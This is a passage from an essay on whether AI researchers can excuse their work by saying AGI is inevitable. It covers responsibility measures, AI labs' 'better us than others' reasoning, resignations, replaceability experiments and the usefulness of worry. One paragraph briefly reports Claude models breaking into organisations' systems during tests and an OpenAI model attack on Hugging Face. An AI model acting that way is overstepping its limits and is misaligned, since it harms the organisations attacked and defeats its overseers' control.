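Under this formula, spare capacity lowers the score. If the company had only 80 engineers and needed them all, each would score $\tfrac{1}{5}$. Hiring 20 more would cut everyone's score to $\tfrac{1}{25}$. If a sixth company joined the race, the other five would each fall from $\tfrac{1}{5}$ to $\tfrac{1}{6}$, though the world would presumably be in more danger. A measure of blame shouldn't fall because a company overstaffs or attracts competitors.

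Chockler and Halpern point out that under American tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, a wrongdoer's responsibility often isn't reduced merely because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. For example, if two children throw stones that hit a $100 bottle at the same time and one child has no money, the owner may be able to recover the full $100 from the other.

A race causes another difficulty. Suppose both children throw accurately, but Suzy's stone arrives first and Billy's passes through the space where the bottle was. Suzy scores either 1 or $\tfrac{1}{2}$, depending on whether we may imagine that Billy's accurate throw would have missed. Billy scores 0. By the same reasoning, the company that builds AGI first would score 1 or $\tfrac{1}{5}$, and the four that were a few weeks behind would score 0, even though they took the same risks. Chockler and Halpern expect that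 a court would probably hold Billy partly responsible.

Their separate measure of blame partly solves this. It is the average degree of responsibility a person should expect, given what she believes before she acts. If the five companies are equally likely to come first and the winner would score $\tfrac{1}{5}$, each has a degree of blame of

$$\tfrac{1}{5} \times \tfrac{1}{5} = \tfrac{1}{25}$$

when the race begins. If the winner would score 1, each has a degree of blame of $\tfrac{1}{5}$. Losing the race doesn't erase it.

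Blame can also depend on what someone ought to have believed. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it can kill patients with high blood pressure. If the danger is well documented, a lawyer can argue that the doctor should have known. AI researchers would find it hard to plead ignorance, because their companies' chief executives publish essays about the dangers of AI.

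*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) also discusses how people's ideas of what is normal affect what they call a cause. If thousands of respectable people build AI for a living, one more person doing so may hardly look like a cause of anything. That may explain why the excuse feels convincing, but it doesn't make the work safer.

Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their score. They deliberately leave out people's intentions and alternatives, which matter a great deal to whether someone acted wrongly. The engineer's $\tfrac{1}{25}$ is therefore a reasonable measure of how far AGI is from depending on her, but she would be wrong to read it as her share of the guilt.

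### "Better us than others"

AI companies also use the argument, usually in George's version, claiming to be more careful than whoever would take their place. In May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." They launched OpenAI with others that December. Anthropic makes a similar case in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, where it describes building a technology that may be extremely dangerous as a "calculated bet". "If powerful AI is coming regardless," the company argues, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to developers who focus on it less.

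The bet can be a good one. Suppose that AGI carries a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if one of the existing companies builds it and 10 per cent if a more careful newcomer does. If the newcomer has a 30 per cent chance of coming first, the overall risk falls from 20 per cent to

$$0.3 \times 10\% + 0.7 \times 20\% = 17\%.$$

But the newcomer also makes the race more intense. If that adds $d$ percentage points to the risk no matter who wins, entering is worthwhile only if $d$ is less than 3. If each year of delay cuts the risk by one point, as assumed earlier, the newcomer would have to bring AGI forward by three years to cancel the benefit. A much smaller speed-up could cancel it if rivals also reacted by testing their models less.

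A careful company can also do good without coming first. It can study the most advanced models and publish what it finds. It can adopt a costly safeguard and put pressure on others to do the same, as Anthropic did with its outside evaluators, which OpenAI then promised to match. When its leaders warn legislators, critics can't easily accuse them of not understanding the technology. If the company's withdrawal would delay AGI by only a few weeks, its presence may not be speeding AGI up much.

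The last point is less reassuring than it looks, because a company that would be easy to replace today may have had a large effect when it entered the field. No other company matched OpenAI's GPT-4 for a year, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. OpenAI might have moved more slowly if it had stayed so far ahead, although nobody can know.

Acting on the argument also seems to give others a reason to make it. Altman and Musk didn't trust Google, so they started OpenAI. Several of OpenAI's leading researchers came to distrust its direction and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk fell out with OpenAI and started xAI in 2023. Each founder could believe that the world needed one more careful company, and the result was four companies racing instead of one.

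At most one company can be the most careful, and each is a poor judge of whether it is the one. Its staff will hear more about its own safety work than about its rivals', and they stand to become rich if they conclude that it should carry on. The example also assumed a generous gap in risk, 10 per cent against 20. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed that three versions of Claude had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, after a configuration error gave them internet access. The disclosure came days after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face. If the careful company's risk were 18 per cent, entering would lower the overall risk by only 0.6 points, and a slightly faster race would outweigh that.

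### Leaving and staying

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He had joined Anthropic earlier that year, partly because of its reputation for safety, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly.

Coxon also explained why people who fear AI keep building it. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces his thread in Turkish. He thought many people at OpenAI had never fully absorbed the danger, while people at Anthropic understood it well but believed that nobody else would behave responsibly, so they had to get there first. Chivers (2026) summarises his view of Anthropic the same way in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*. Coxon is a critic describing his former employer,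 but his account closely matches Anthropic's own talk of a calculated bet.

He objected that a company needs extraordinary confidence to make such a bet, because it has to be sure that no better path exists, and he thought one might. The Hugging Face attack had made an agreement between American companies more achievable, and he suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He asked researchers whether they would keep their heads down and tell themselves that it was happening anyway, or "call for different conditions", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*.

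Coxon conceded that his resignation wouldn't slow the race by itself, but he rejected the conclusion that this would excuse him for continuing the work.

Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. But he didn't announce that he was leaving too. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes an Anthropic insider, whom The Next Web identifies as Hubinger, putting the risk above 10 per cent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one.

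The two men can agree about the danger and both act reasonably, because their jobs differ. Coxon's job was to make models more capable. If he doubted that this was good, his replacement's willingness to do it was a weak reason to continue. Hubinger's job is to make models safer, and access to Anthropic's newest models probably helps. For him $H$ may be small, and he may do more good now than he would elsewhere.

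That defence of staying works only if the company acts on what its safety researchers find. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, left in autumn 2026 after more than three years. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he had thought he should stay and fight for a different culture, but found this nearly impossible because the company was moving so fast.

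Staying isn't always the employee's choice either. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes how OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang that autumn. They had been raising concerns internally about new model designs that might be harder to understand and control. OpenAI said it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for speaking out. The researchers dispute this and say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Whoever is right, employees who try to change a company from inside may lose their access when they press hardest or look for help outside.

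People outside the companies disagree about whether to take such jobs at all. In a forum thread called *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked at OpenAI / Anthropic / Deepmind worked on safety?*, one participant wanted to stop promoting AGI companies as places to work, so that idealistic people would think twice before building a career there. Another agreed that a safety researcher shouldn't take a purely ceremonial role if she had other good options, but wasn't ready to conclude that nobody should join. In practice, it is hard to tell when a role has become ceremonial, and a researcher can always decide that her presence will matter for the next model. To guard against this, she could write down, before she starts, what she expects to change within a year and what would make her leave.

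### Weizenbaum on inevitability

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had made the general charge fifty years earlier. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions, and he was dismayed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he called the belief that technological and social change is inevitable "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience". He argued that it relieves everyone who holds it of responsibility, even though people still act and decide.

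Leahy made a similar accusation in a 2024 exchange that Mowshowitz preserved, telling Roon that his ethic of duty amounted to "I was just following orders." He also told a story, which he asked readers to treat as fictional, about AI researchers who became convinced that their company was leading everyone to ruin. They drove into the desert and took LSD instead of quitting or confronting their chief executive, and came back feeling much calmer.

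Weizenbaum's charge is about how the belief affects people, so it doesn't show that the belief is false. AGI might be inevitable even if its builders find that convenient to believe. Some people who believe it also still feel responsible. Coxon knew that the race would continue without him, but he still didn't want to take part in it.

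## What do people do when they believe they are replaceable?

Economists have tested something close to Weizenbaum's charge. They offered people money to cause harm, and varied how likely someone else was to cause the same harm anyway.

### Eight people and eight mice

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, recruited 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, and offered each of them €10 to let a mouse die. Participants watched a video of mice dying in gas and read that each mouse was young and healthy and would live about two years if they saved it. They learned only afterwards that laboratories had bred these mice, found them unsuitable for research and would normally have killed them all.

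Of the 252 participants, 124 each decided alone about one mouse. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, without seeing one another's choices. Anyone in a group who chose the money got €10, but if even one member chose it, all eight of the group's mice died.

Among people deciding alone, 46.0 per cent took the money, compared with 58.6 per cent of those in groups. If being in a group made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about one in 25 such experiments. All the mice were killed in all 16 groups.

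A group member could save the mice only if the other seven all refused the money. If each of them refused with probability 0.54, as people did when deciding alone, the chance of this was

$$0.54^7 \approx 0.013,$$

or about 1.3 per cent. In fact only 41.4 per cent of group members refused, which lowers the chance to 0.2 per cent.

Such a small chance can persuade even someone who cares a lot about mice. Let $p$ be the chance that the other seven refuse, and let $c$ be how bad she thinks the deaths of eight mice are, in euros. If she takes the money, she gets $10 - c$. If she refuses, the mice still die with probability $1-p$, so she can expect $-(1-p)c$. Taking the money is better when

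$$c < \frac{10}{p}.$$

If the decision is hers alone, $p$ is 1 and she takes the €10 only if avoiding the deaths is worth less than that to her. If $p$ is 1.3 per cent, she takes it unless avoiding them is worth more than about €750 to her.

Participants seem to have considered whether refusing would make a difference. Right after choosing, they estimated the chance that everyone else in their group had refused, which would have made their own choice decisive. The lower the estimate, the more likely they were to have taken the money, with a rank correlation of −0.54 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Most overestimated their chance of being decisive, so more accurate beliefs would probably have led even more of them to take the money.

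Among people who thought they had no chance of saving the mice, 17.9 per cent still refused the money, as Glover's Solzhenitsyn principle recommends.

### What people learn from the first round

Falk and colleagues repeated the experiment with 481 new participants and a charity that helps children with cancer. People deciding alone could keep €10 or give the charity €15. Groups of eight could give it €120, but only if all eight members refused the money. The results were similar to the earlier ones. 39.7 per cent of people deciding alone kept the money, compared with 58.3 per cent of those in groups, and no group made the donation.

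Participants then learned their group's result and unexpectedly had to choose again. This time 70.8 per cent of group members, having learned that refusing achieved nothing, kept the money. People deciding alone hardly changed their choices, so repetition by itself doesn't explain the increase.

In a third version, the members of 30 groups of eight chose one after another, knowing what earlier members of their group had done. About 32 per cent took the money when nobody before them had, compared with about 95 per cent once somebody had. Only two groups saved the donation.

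In the first round, 43.3 per cent of the people who went first took the money, about the same as people deciding alone. Those who refused may have hoped to set an example, or didn't want the blame for being the first to take it. On average, first movers thought there was a 31 per cent chance that everyone after them would refuse, but only two of the 17 who refused saw their group make the donation. In the second round, 76.7 per cent of first movers took the money.

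### A market where anyone can take your place

In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) studied the excuse in a setting closer to business. Five buyers and five sellers traded with each other, and each trade cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine. The first trades were worth €3.80 to the buyer and seller together, and the last only €0.20, so someone who made one of the last trades might gain €0.10 by cancelling a €1.50 donation.

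They compared three markets, with 100 participants in each.

| | Trades allowed per person | Share of possible trades made | Participants who attempted the €0.20 trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single-unit market** | 1 of 5 | 75.5% | 16% |
| **Limited market** | 3 of 15 | 78.3% | 32% |
| **Unrestricted market** | 15 of 15 | 99% | 83% |

In the first two markets, a trader who held back reduced the number of possible trades, because nobody else could use her allowance. In the unrestricted market, anyone else could make the trades she declined, so holding back had no effect unless nearly everyone did it. When the same people decided alone, only 9 per cent would cancel a donation for €0.20.

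Many participants tried to trade in the unrestricted market, although a few unscrupulous people could have made all the trades. Even among the half of participants who cared more about the donations, 72 per cent attempted the least profitable trades. When Ziegler and colleagues formed groups of people who all cared about as much as the typical participant, these groups made 99.8 per cent of the possible trades.

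Ziegler and colleagues asked participants how their session would judge someone who cancelled a donation for €1. The average answer was close to "somewhat socially inappropriate", and it was about the same after all three markets. So people in the unrestricted market behaved much worse without thinking much better of the behaviour. One of them wrote afterwards that the selfishness had almost made them cry.

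In a later experiment, Ziegler and colleagues changed what people expected others to do. Before the thirteenth trade in an unrestricted market, they showed some participants figures from an earlier session in which most people had tried to make that trade, and showed the rest figures from a session in which nobody had. The first group expected about 7.3 of the nine others to try, and the second group expected about 3.6. On the side of the market that moved first, 70 per cent of the first group then tried to trade, compared with 44 per cent of the second. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the experimenters decided who saw which figures.

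It still doesn't prove that people were calculating their chance of being pivotal, since seeing everyone else trade could also make trading feel normal. When Ziegler and colleagues asked participants how likely it was that a trade depended on them, the answers were unrelated to how many others they expected to trade, and didn't predict trading as those expectations did. The question may have been too hard. But people may also be responding to "everyone is doing it" at least as much as to "it will happen anyway".

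### Can a norm hold people back?

Bartling and Özdemir (2023) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*. They ran experiments on the replacement excuse and concluded that their data were consistent with the possibility that a clear social norm limits its effect. The 2017 working paper of the same title made a stronger claim, that people use the excuse when no norm classifies the selfish act as immoral but not when one does.

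Participants in Ziegler and colleagues' study had a norm but ignored it. This may be because "somewhat inappropriate" is a rather weak norm, and people might obey a stronger one. It may also be because a norm loses its force when people can see that almost nobody else follows it.

Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, tried to resolve the disagreement by studying about 2,400 adults chosen to represent the German population. In one choice, participants picked either a flight from Munich to Paris or a train that cost €25 more. For a fifth of the participants, one of their choices had real consequences. Choosing the flight could earn them €25, and choosing the train could trigger a donation that would cut carbon dioxide emissions by 156 kilograms. Some participants first read that the flight would leave anyway and that someone else might take their place on it. They were 5.5 percentage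 points more likely to choose the flight than people who had not read this.

The same excuse raised the share of people choosing a cheaper, more polluting T-shirt by a similar amount, though the evidence was weaker. It had no clear effect on whether people bought apples from New Zealand. These preliminary results suggest that the excuse influences ordinary adults as well as students, and that its effect can be small when someone only reads it in a sentence.

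Danzer and Holzmann also tried a different excuse, that a seat might stay empty if the participant didn't fly. This raised the share choosing the flight by 12.1 points, more than twice as much as the other excuse did. The excuse gives no reason to expect other people to fly, but it also raised participants' estimates of how many others would choose the flight by 6.0 points. People may therefore adjust their beliefs about others to suit what they want to do. To check for this in the charity experiment, Falk and colleagues asked 87 outsiders, who had no choice to justify, to predict what the groups would do. The outsiders' estimates were about the same as the participants', which suggests that self-serving beliefs weren't a large part of the effect there.

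### The dispute over the 2013 market study

Falk and Szech's experiment in *Morals and Markets* (2013) started much of this research. They reported that 46 per cent of people deciding alone would let a mouse die for €10, but 72 per cent of sellers bargaining with a buyer would do so for €10 or less. They concluded that markets erode morals.

In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) pointed out that the people deciding alone had chosen once, while the traders had bargained ten times. They ran their own version, in which taking up to 20 Swiss francs cancelled a 60-franc donation for surgery on a leprosy patient in India. They tested the effects of the market and of repetition separately. The table shows the share of participants who were willing at least once to cancel the donation for 10 francs or less.

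| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **No market** | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| **Market** | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Repetition had a much larger effect than the market, which made almost no difference. Part of the effect of repetition comes from the counting method, because a person who lapsed once in ten rounds counts as willing. Based on their typical choice over the ten rounds, about 57 per cent of people were willing, with or without a market.

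Ziegler and colleagues reach a different conclusion about the market. In their single-unit market, 89 per cent of participants cancelled a donation for €1.50 or less at least once in four rounds, compared with 59 per cent of people who made the same number of decisions alone. Neither study explains why the results differ.

This dispute matters less for the replacement excuse than it might seem. In Bartling and colleagues' market, two people bargained and either could save the donation by refusing, so neither was replaceable. In the mouse experiment, Falk and colleagues compared individuals with groups using a single decision by each person, so repetition can't explain the result. However, the 2013 study and the later one both report 124 people deciding alone, with the same share taking the money. The two studies probably share those participants and, if so, aren't fully independent evidence.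 The charity experiment is therefore important because it found the same pattern with new people.

### How the belief can make itself true

People who expect others to go ahead are more likely to go ahead themselves, which gives anyone who sees or anticipates this more reason to expect others to go ahead. Ziegler and colleagues call this a "self-fulfilling cycle", and it can start with only a few selfish people.

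Falk and colleagues' estimates are detailed enough to follow the cycle step by step. From participants' choices and beliefs, they estimated how much people minded the deaths of eight mice. About 14 per cent would refuse the money whatever they expected others to do. Only about 9 per cent would take it if they knew that the fate of all eight mice depended on them. (The 46 per cent who took it when deciding alone had only one mouse at stake.) Suppose everyone in a group of eight starts by expecting the others to behave as if each were deciding alone, and then revises that expectation. Putting the estimates into the rule $c < 10/p$ gives:

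| Step | Chance that the other seven all refuse | Share who then take the money |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | Each person thinks it is up to her | 9% |
| **1** | 52% | 22% |
| **2** | 17% | 55% |
| **3** | 0.4% | 86% |

Everyone now takes the money except those who would never take it, only because people have changed what they expect of the others, and not because they care less about mice.

The size of the group matters a lot. If only three people decided about the same eight mice, these estimates would allow two stable outcomes. If everyone expected restraint, about 14 per cent would take the money and the mice would survive 63 per cent of the time. If everyone expected the others to take it, about 85 per cent would, and the mice would almost always die. The tipping point comes when each person thinks any given other person is 66 per cent likely to take the money. Three identical people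 could therefore end up in either situation, and whichever one they expected would prove correct. With two people, only the better outcome is stable.

But pessimists can also be right without having caused anything. If members of the original groups had taken the money only as often as people deciding about one mouse, the chance that at least one of the eight would take it was still

$$1 - 0.54^8 \approx 99.3\%.$$

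The mice would have died even if nobody had used the replacement excuse. With the 9 per cent estimate, however, 47 per cent of groups would have saved their mice if each member had acted as though the outcome depended on her. That estimate assumes that how much people care about mice does not affect what they expect of others, which may not be true.

The same question arises with AGI. If even one capable company would build it whatever the others did, then AGI is coming for the reason Roon gave, and changing what people expect won't prevent it. Somebody would have to stop that company. If the companies are in a stag hunt, then they are building AGI largely because they expect the others to, and good evidence that the others are slowing could reverse that expectation.

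Coxon's account of Anthropic suggests that such expectations are part of what drives the AI race. Companies may also be misjudging one another. After trading in the unrestricted market, Ziegler and colleagues' participants underestimated how much their peers cared about the donations, because they had seen how people behaved when restraint was useless. A company that watches its rivals train larger and larger models could make the same mistake about what those rivals want. The quick endorsements of Amodei's September essay may have corrected some of these misjudgments. But the participants who changed their behaviour had seen figures on what other people had done, which is much better evidence than a chief executive's statement that he would like to slow down.

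### Voters and regulation

Belief in inevitability could also protect AI companies from regulation, if voters decide there is no point in asking for it. The closest of these experiments is about climate policy. In a dissertation, Holzmann (2026) made some participants feel more replaceable by letting other consumers buy whatever they gave up. Participants then voted on a price for carbon dioxide emissions. Feeling replaceable lowered support for the price by five percentage points when the revenue went into the government's general budget, but not under the two other plans for spending it.

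Belief in inevitability could just as easily strengthen voters' support for regulation as weaken it. Someone who thinks her own restraint is useless because others will replace her has a good reason to want a rule that binds everybody. Tolga Bilge reasoned this way about OpenAI when he replied to Roon. The effect probably depends on whether people think "nobody can stop this" includes governments.

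None of these experiments involved AI. To test the idea directly, researchers could show a random half of a survey sample the claim that AGI is inevitable, then ask everyone whether they support particular laws. They would need to test "no company can stop it alone" separately from "no government can stop it", since the first might increase support and the second reduce it. Researchers can't infer the effect from the November 2026 elections, in which voters backed restrictions on data centres, because ballots don't record whether voters thought AGI could be stopped.

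### From students to AI laboratories

Ziegler and colleagues' participants were 21 years old on average and earned about €20 for an hour or two. A senior AI researcher may have millions of dollars at stake, and may believe that the harm could include human extinction. Raising both the reward and the harm could shift her choice in either direction, because under the rule $c < 10/p$ it depends on how the harm compares with the reward and how likely she is to make a difference.

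The participants also knew exactly what harm they were causing, so the experiments apply only to AI researchers who have doubts about their work.

Some differences suggest that the excuse would be stronger at AI companies than in the experiments. Students couldn't choose which experiment they joined, whereas people who object strongly to building AGI can avoid AI companies or leave them, as Coxon did. Those who stay are therefore more likely to accept the excuse, or never to have needed it. Researchers also hear for years that AGI is coming regardless, while in the charity experiment one disappointing round was enough to make people more selfish.

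Other differences suggest that being replaceable may affect AI researchers less than it affected the students. Researchers can persuade each other, but members of the mouse groups chose at the same moment and couldn't. Researchers also have reputations, while nobody in Bonn could tell who had taken the money. And a student was easy to replace, because any one of the other seven could kill all the mice, whereas replacing a researcher is usually slower and less complete.

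The direction of the effect is therefore more likely to carry over to AI researchers than its size. People in Bonn, in Amsterdam and across Germany did more harm, at least in some choices, when they had reason to think that someone else would do it anyway. But the mouse experiment doesn't show that the excuse makes AI researchers 12.6 percentage points more willing to do dangerous work.

Ziegler and colleagues found that a limit on each trader prevented much of the harm, because each person's choice still made a difference to the outcome. They expect regulators to have less success with a single quota for the whole market, since other traders can take whatever one trader leaves unused. A government that wanted AI companies to feel responsible for their restraint might do better to limit each company's largest training run than to set one total for the industry and let the companies compete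 for it.

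## Does worry do any good?

Roon claims in step 4 of the argument that worry about what one cannot control is idle. Suppose a woman has to wait a week for the result of a biopsy. Her fear fits its object, because she may have cancer. But the fear doesn't help her, because nothing she does this week will change the result, and it harms her if it keeps her awake. Showing that a worry is useless therefore doesn't show that there is nothing to fear. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson use the term "moralistic fallacy" for inferring that an emotion doesn't fit its object because it would be wrong to feel it.

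Whether it is fitting to fear AGI depends mostly on how dangerous AGI is. Roon puts the chance of catastrophe below one per cent, so he sees little to fear. Someone who puts it at 20 per cent has a fitting fear even if she can do nothing about it. Fear that AGI will come early is fitting only if an early AGI would be more dangerous or would make people lose something sooner.

### What is up to us

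Epictetus, a former slave who taught Stoic philosophy around AD 100, thought people could free themselves from anxiety by caring only about what they control. His *Handbook* opens with the claim that our judgements, desires and choices are up to us, but our health, property and reputation are not.

On this division, the arrival of AGI isn't up to anyone, including Sam Altman, who could fall ill or lose his job tomorrow. But passing an exam and raising a healthy child aren't up to anyone either. People have partial control over most things they care about, so the philosopher William Irvine adds a category for it in *A Guide to the Good Life* (2009). A tennis player can't guarantee that she will win, so he advises her to aim at playing as well as she can.

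Aiming only to play well works in tennis because playing well is also the best way to win. It is riskier for someone campaigning for a law on AI. If her goal is only to campaign as well as she can, she may be content with a hundred well-written letters that no legislator reads. She has to care enough about the result to notice that the letters aren't working.

Epictetus didn't recommend neglecting results either. In the *Discourses* he says that a traveller planning a sea voyage can choose the captain, the crew and the day of departure. If a storm then comes up, handling it is the captain's business, and the traveller should stay calm even if the ship sinks. Roon's advice suits a passenger already in the storm, but his critics think we can still make choices that affect the outcome.

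### Duty without fretting

Roon's rule is to do one's duty "without fretting about the outcome." He called it several thousand years old and cited Arjuna, the warrior in the Bhagavad Gita. Arjuna doesn't want to fight because his relatives and teachers are in the opposing army. The god Krishna, his charioteer, tells him that he has a right to his actions but never to their fruits, and that he must not become attached to inaction.

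Roon's rule resembles this, but the Gita doesn't tell people to ignore consequences. Krishna tells Arjuna to act for the good of the world rather than for his own reward. In the last chapter he divides actions into three classes, and the lowest includes those that people begin in delusion, without considering the consequences or the injury to others. Someone could follow this teaching and still think hard about what AGI might do.

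The two duties also have different origins. Arjuna was born into the warrior class, and the god Krishna confirms his duty. Roon found his own, so Leahy could object that such an ethic justifies anything. Mowshowitz, who hadn't read the Gita, distrusted even Arjuna's case, because one of Krishna's arguments for killing is that the soul can't die. The economist Amartya Sen has also defended Arjuna's doubts about a war that would kill so many people.

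Roon also argued, more practically, that great work needs the same commitment as choosing a life partner, which people don't reconsider each time they meet someone attractive. Mowshowitz agreed that nobody can reargue a decision every day, but thought people should reopen it when circumstances change or they learn something important. He put choosing a life partner near the extreme where almost nothing should reopen the question, and building AGI at the opposite extreme.

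Leahy rejected the whole search for calm. He wanted a good world, and did not accept that an attitude is justified because it makes people feel better. He is right that calm isn't the goal. A pill that removed the fear of fire would make people feel better, but more of them would die in fires. But Roon replied that stress and anxiety make people less able to act. If that is true, someone who shares Leahy's goal should want people to be calmer, at least up to a point.

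### Anxiety as a prompt to think

In *The Anxious Mind*, the philosopher Kurth (2018) argues that some anxiety improves decisions. He thinks anxiety is a response to uncertainty about a possible threat or a hard choice. What he calls practical anxiety arises when someone doesn't know what she ought to do, and it prompts her to gather information, reconsider and be careful.

One of his examples is Henry Marsh, a neurosurgeon who has done more than 400 brain operations. When Marsh removes a tumour, cutting too little leaves some of it behind and cutting too much damages healthy brain. He stops when he feels more anxious, which he attributes to his experience.

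The case of John Woolman, an eighteenth-century abolitionist, is closer to an AI engineer's situation. Woolman's employer sold an enslaved woman and told him to write the bill of sale. Woolman felt uneasy but wrote it, because he was an employee following an instruction and the buyer was an elderly member of his own religious society. His distress persisted, and as they completed the sale he told his employer and the buyer that he thought slavery was inconsistent with Christianity. Kurth credits the anxiety with making Woolman notice that he might be doing wrong and then reconsider.

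Kurth also thinks anxiety can be part of good character. A man whose mother has Alzheimer's and has always dreaded nursing homes may have to decide whether to put her in one. We would think less of him if he felt no unease. By the same reasoning, we might think less of an engineer who believed her work had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and felt nothing about it.

These examples show that anxiety can help, but not how often it does. Kurth acknowledges a review that found that anxiety mostly harms people's performance when others are evaluating them. He also quotes the psychologist David Barlow, who cites a 1908 experiment by Yerkes and Dodson as evidence that moderate anxiety improves performance. That experiment measured how quickly mice learned to avoid electric shocks of different strengths, so it is weak evidence about surgeons or engineers.

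Practical anxiety is also different from worry, if worry means repeated anxious thought. Marsh's anxiety ends in a decision to stop cutting. If he lay awake every night thinking about tumours, he would probably operate worse.

### Feeling in control

A small experiment from 1989 shows how much a sense of control can affect anxiety. William Sanderson, Ronald Rapee and David Barlow had 20 patients with panic disorder breathe air containing extra carbon dioxide, which often brings on panic. They told the patients that whenever a light was on, they could reduce the gas by turning a dial, but the dial wasn't connected to anything. The light stayed on for ten patients and off for the other ten. Two of the patients with the light on had panic attacks, compared with eight of those with it off.

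Larger studies support this, though they are only correlational. A 2014 meta-analysis by Matthew Gallagher, Kate Bentley and Barlow of 51 studies with about 11,000 people found that those who felt less in control tended to be more anxious. Anxiety may also make people feel less in control.

The useless dial shows that people can become calmer without gaining any power, so calm isn't evidence that someone has control over her situation. A safety committee with no authority might reassure an AI company's staff as much as one with authority would.

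Worry can also be a poor guide to what will happen. In 2020 Lucas LaFreniere and Michelle Newman published a study in which 29 people with generalized anxiety disorder wrote down their worries for ten days and later checked whether they had come true. About 91 per cent of their predictions hadn't. Checking is a good remedy for everyday worries, but it can't settle a fear of human extinction, because nobody would survive to confirm that the fear had come true.

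Roon gave his own record as a reason for calm, saying that he had been wrong each time a deployment worried him. Mowshowitz answered that most concerns people raise ought to turn out fine. If investigating a concern costs $c$ and missing a real problem costs $L$, it is worth investigating when the chance $p$ that the problem is real satisfies

$$p > \frac{c}{L}.$$

If investigating a concern takes ten working days and missing a real problem would lose a thousand, a concern with a 2 per cent chance of being right is worth raising, even though forty-nine out of fifty such concerns will be false alarms.

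### Can fear make people act?

Psychologists have studied this mostly through fear appeals, messages that try to frighten people into following some advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments on 248 samples, totalling 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. The paper measured the effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour in standard deviations ($d$).

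The average effect was $d = 0.29$, so a typical person who saw the frightening message scored higher than about 61 per cent of the comparison group. Messages that included a statement that people could follow the advice, or that the advice would work, had an effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages without one. Very frightening messages worked no better than moderately frightening ones, although this comparison is based on only 21 samples. Advice to do something once had about twice the effect of advice to do it repeatedly, 0.43 against 0.21.

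Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which fear appeals backfired. But their comparisons between kinds of message are correlational, since messages about vaccines differ from messages about exercise in many ways. And because only 71 of the 248 samples measured whether people felt afraid, the study is more about the effects of frightening messages than the effects of fear.

A frightening message can reassure people that the recommended action works, or that they are able to take it. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) separated the two in a meta-analysis of 158 comparisons. Frightening messages had more influence on intentions and behaviour when they said the recommended action works. Saying that people were capable of doing it made no clear difference. In 19 comparisons from experiments that deliberately varied reassurance, adding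 it to a frightening message had a large effect of 0.79. But most of those experiments added both kinds together, and only one varied them independently.

This matters for AI because most people know they can write to a legislator but doubt that it will do any good.

Other researchers think fear is useless without such reassurance. Peters, Ruiter and Kok, in *Threatening communication* (2013), found only six experiments that varied both the threat and the reassurance and then measured behaviour. In these experiments, threats changed behaviour when people had reason to think they could deal with the danger ($d = 0.31$), but not otherwise. An earlier review by Witte and Allen, *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), found that frightened people may try to control the fear instead of the danger, for example by avoiding the subject. Leahy's story about the researchers who took LSD in the desert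 and came home calmer would be an extreme case of this.

These reviews disagree about whether fear has any effect by itself, but all of them favour telling people about something that works. So if a campaigner describes extinction vividly and then says that nobody can stop the companies, much of the fear she causes probably does no good.

Four-fifths of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's review were about health, where the person who acts usually gets the benefit. A tetanus vaccine, for example, protects the person who gets it, whatever her neighbours do. For messages about the environment, where one person's action achieves little unless others join in, the effect was only 0.06. Tannenbaum and colleagues had found 0.24 for messages about the environment and society, but that estimate was so uncertain that the true figure could be close to zero. AI is more like the environment than health,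 because one person can do little about it alone.

Worry that arises outside experiments can also go with useful action. Jennifer Hay, Kevin McCaul and Renee Magnan reviewed 12 studies that measured women's worry about breast cancer and then tracked who went for screening. Women who worried more were slightly more likely to go, with a correlation of 0.12. They could act on their worry by making an appointment, and worrying more after that served no further purpose.

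### What climate anxiety can teach us

The closest large body of evidence on worry about a global danger is research on climate change. In 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries and found that 59 per cent were very or extremely worried about climate change. More than 45 per cent said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives.

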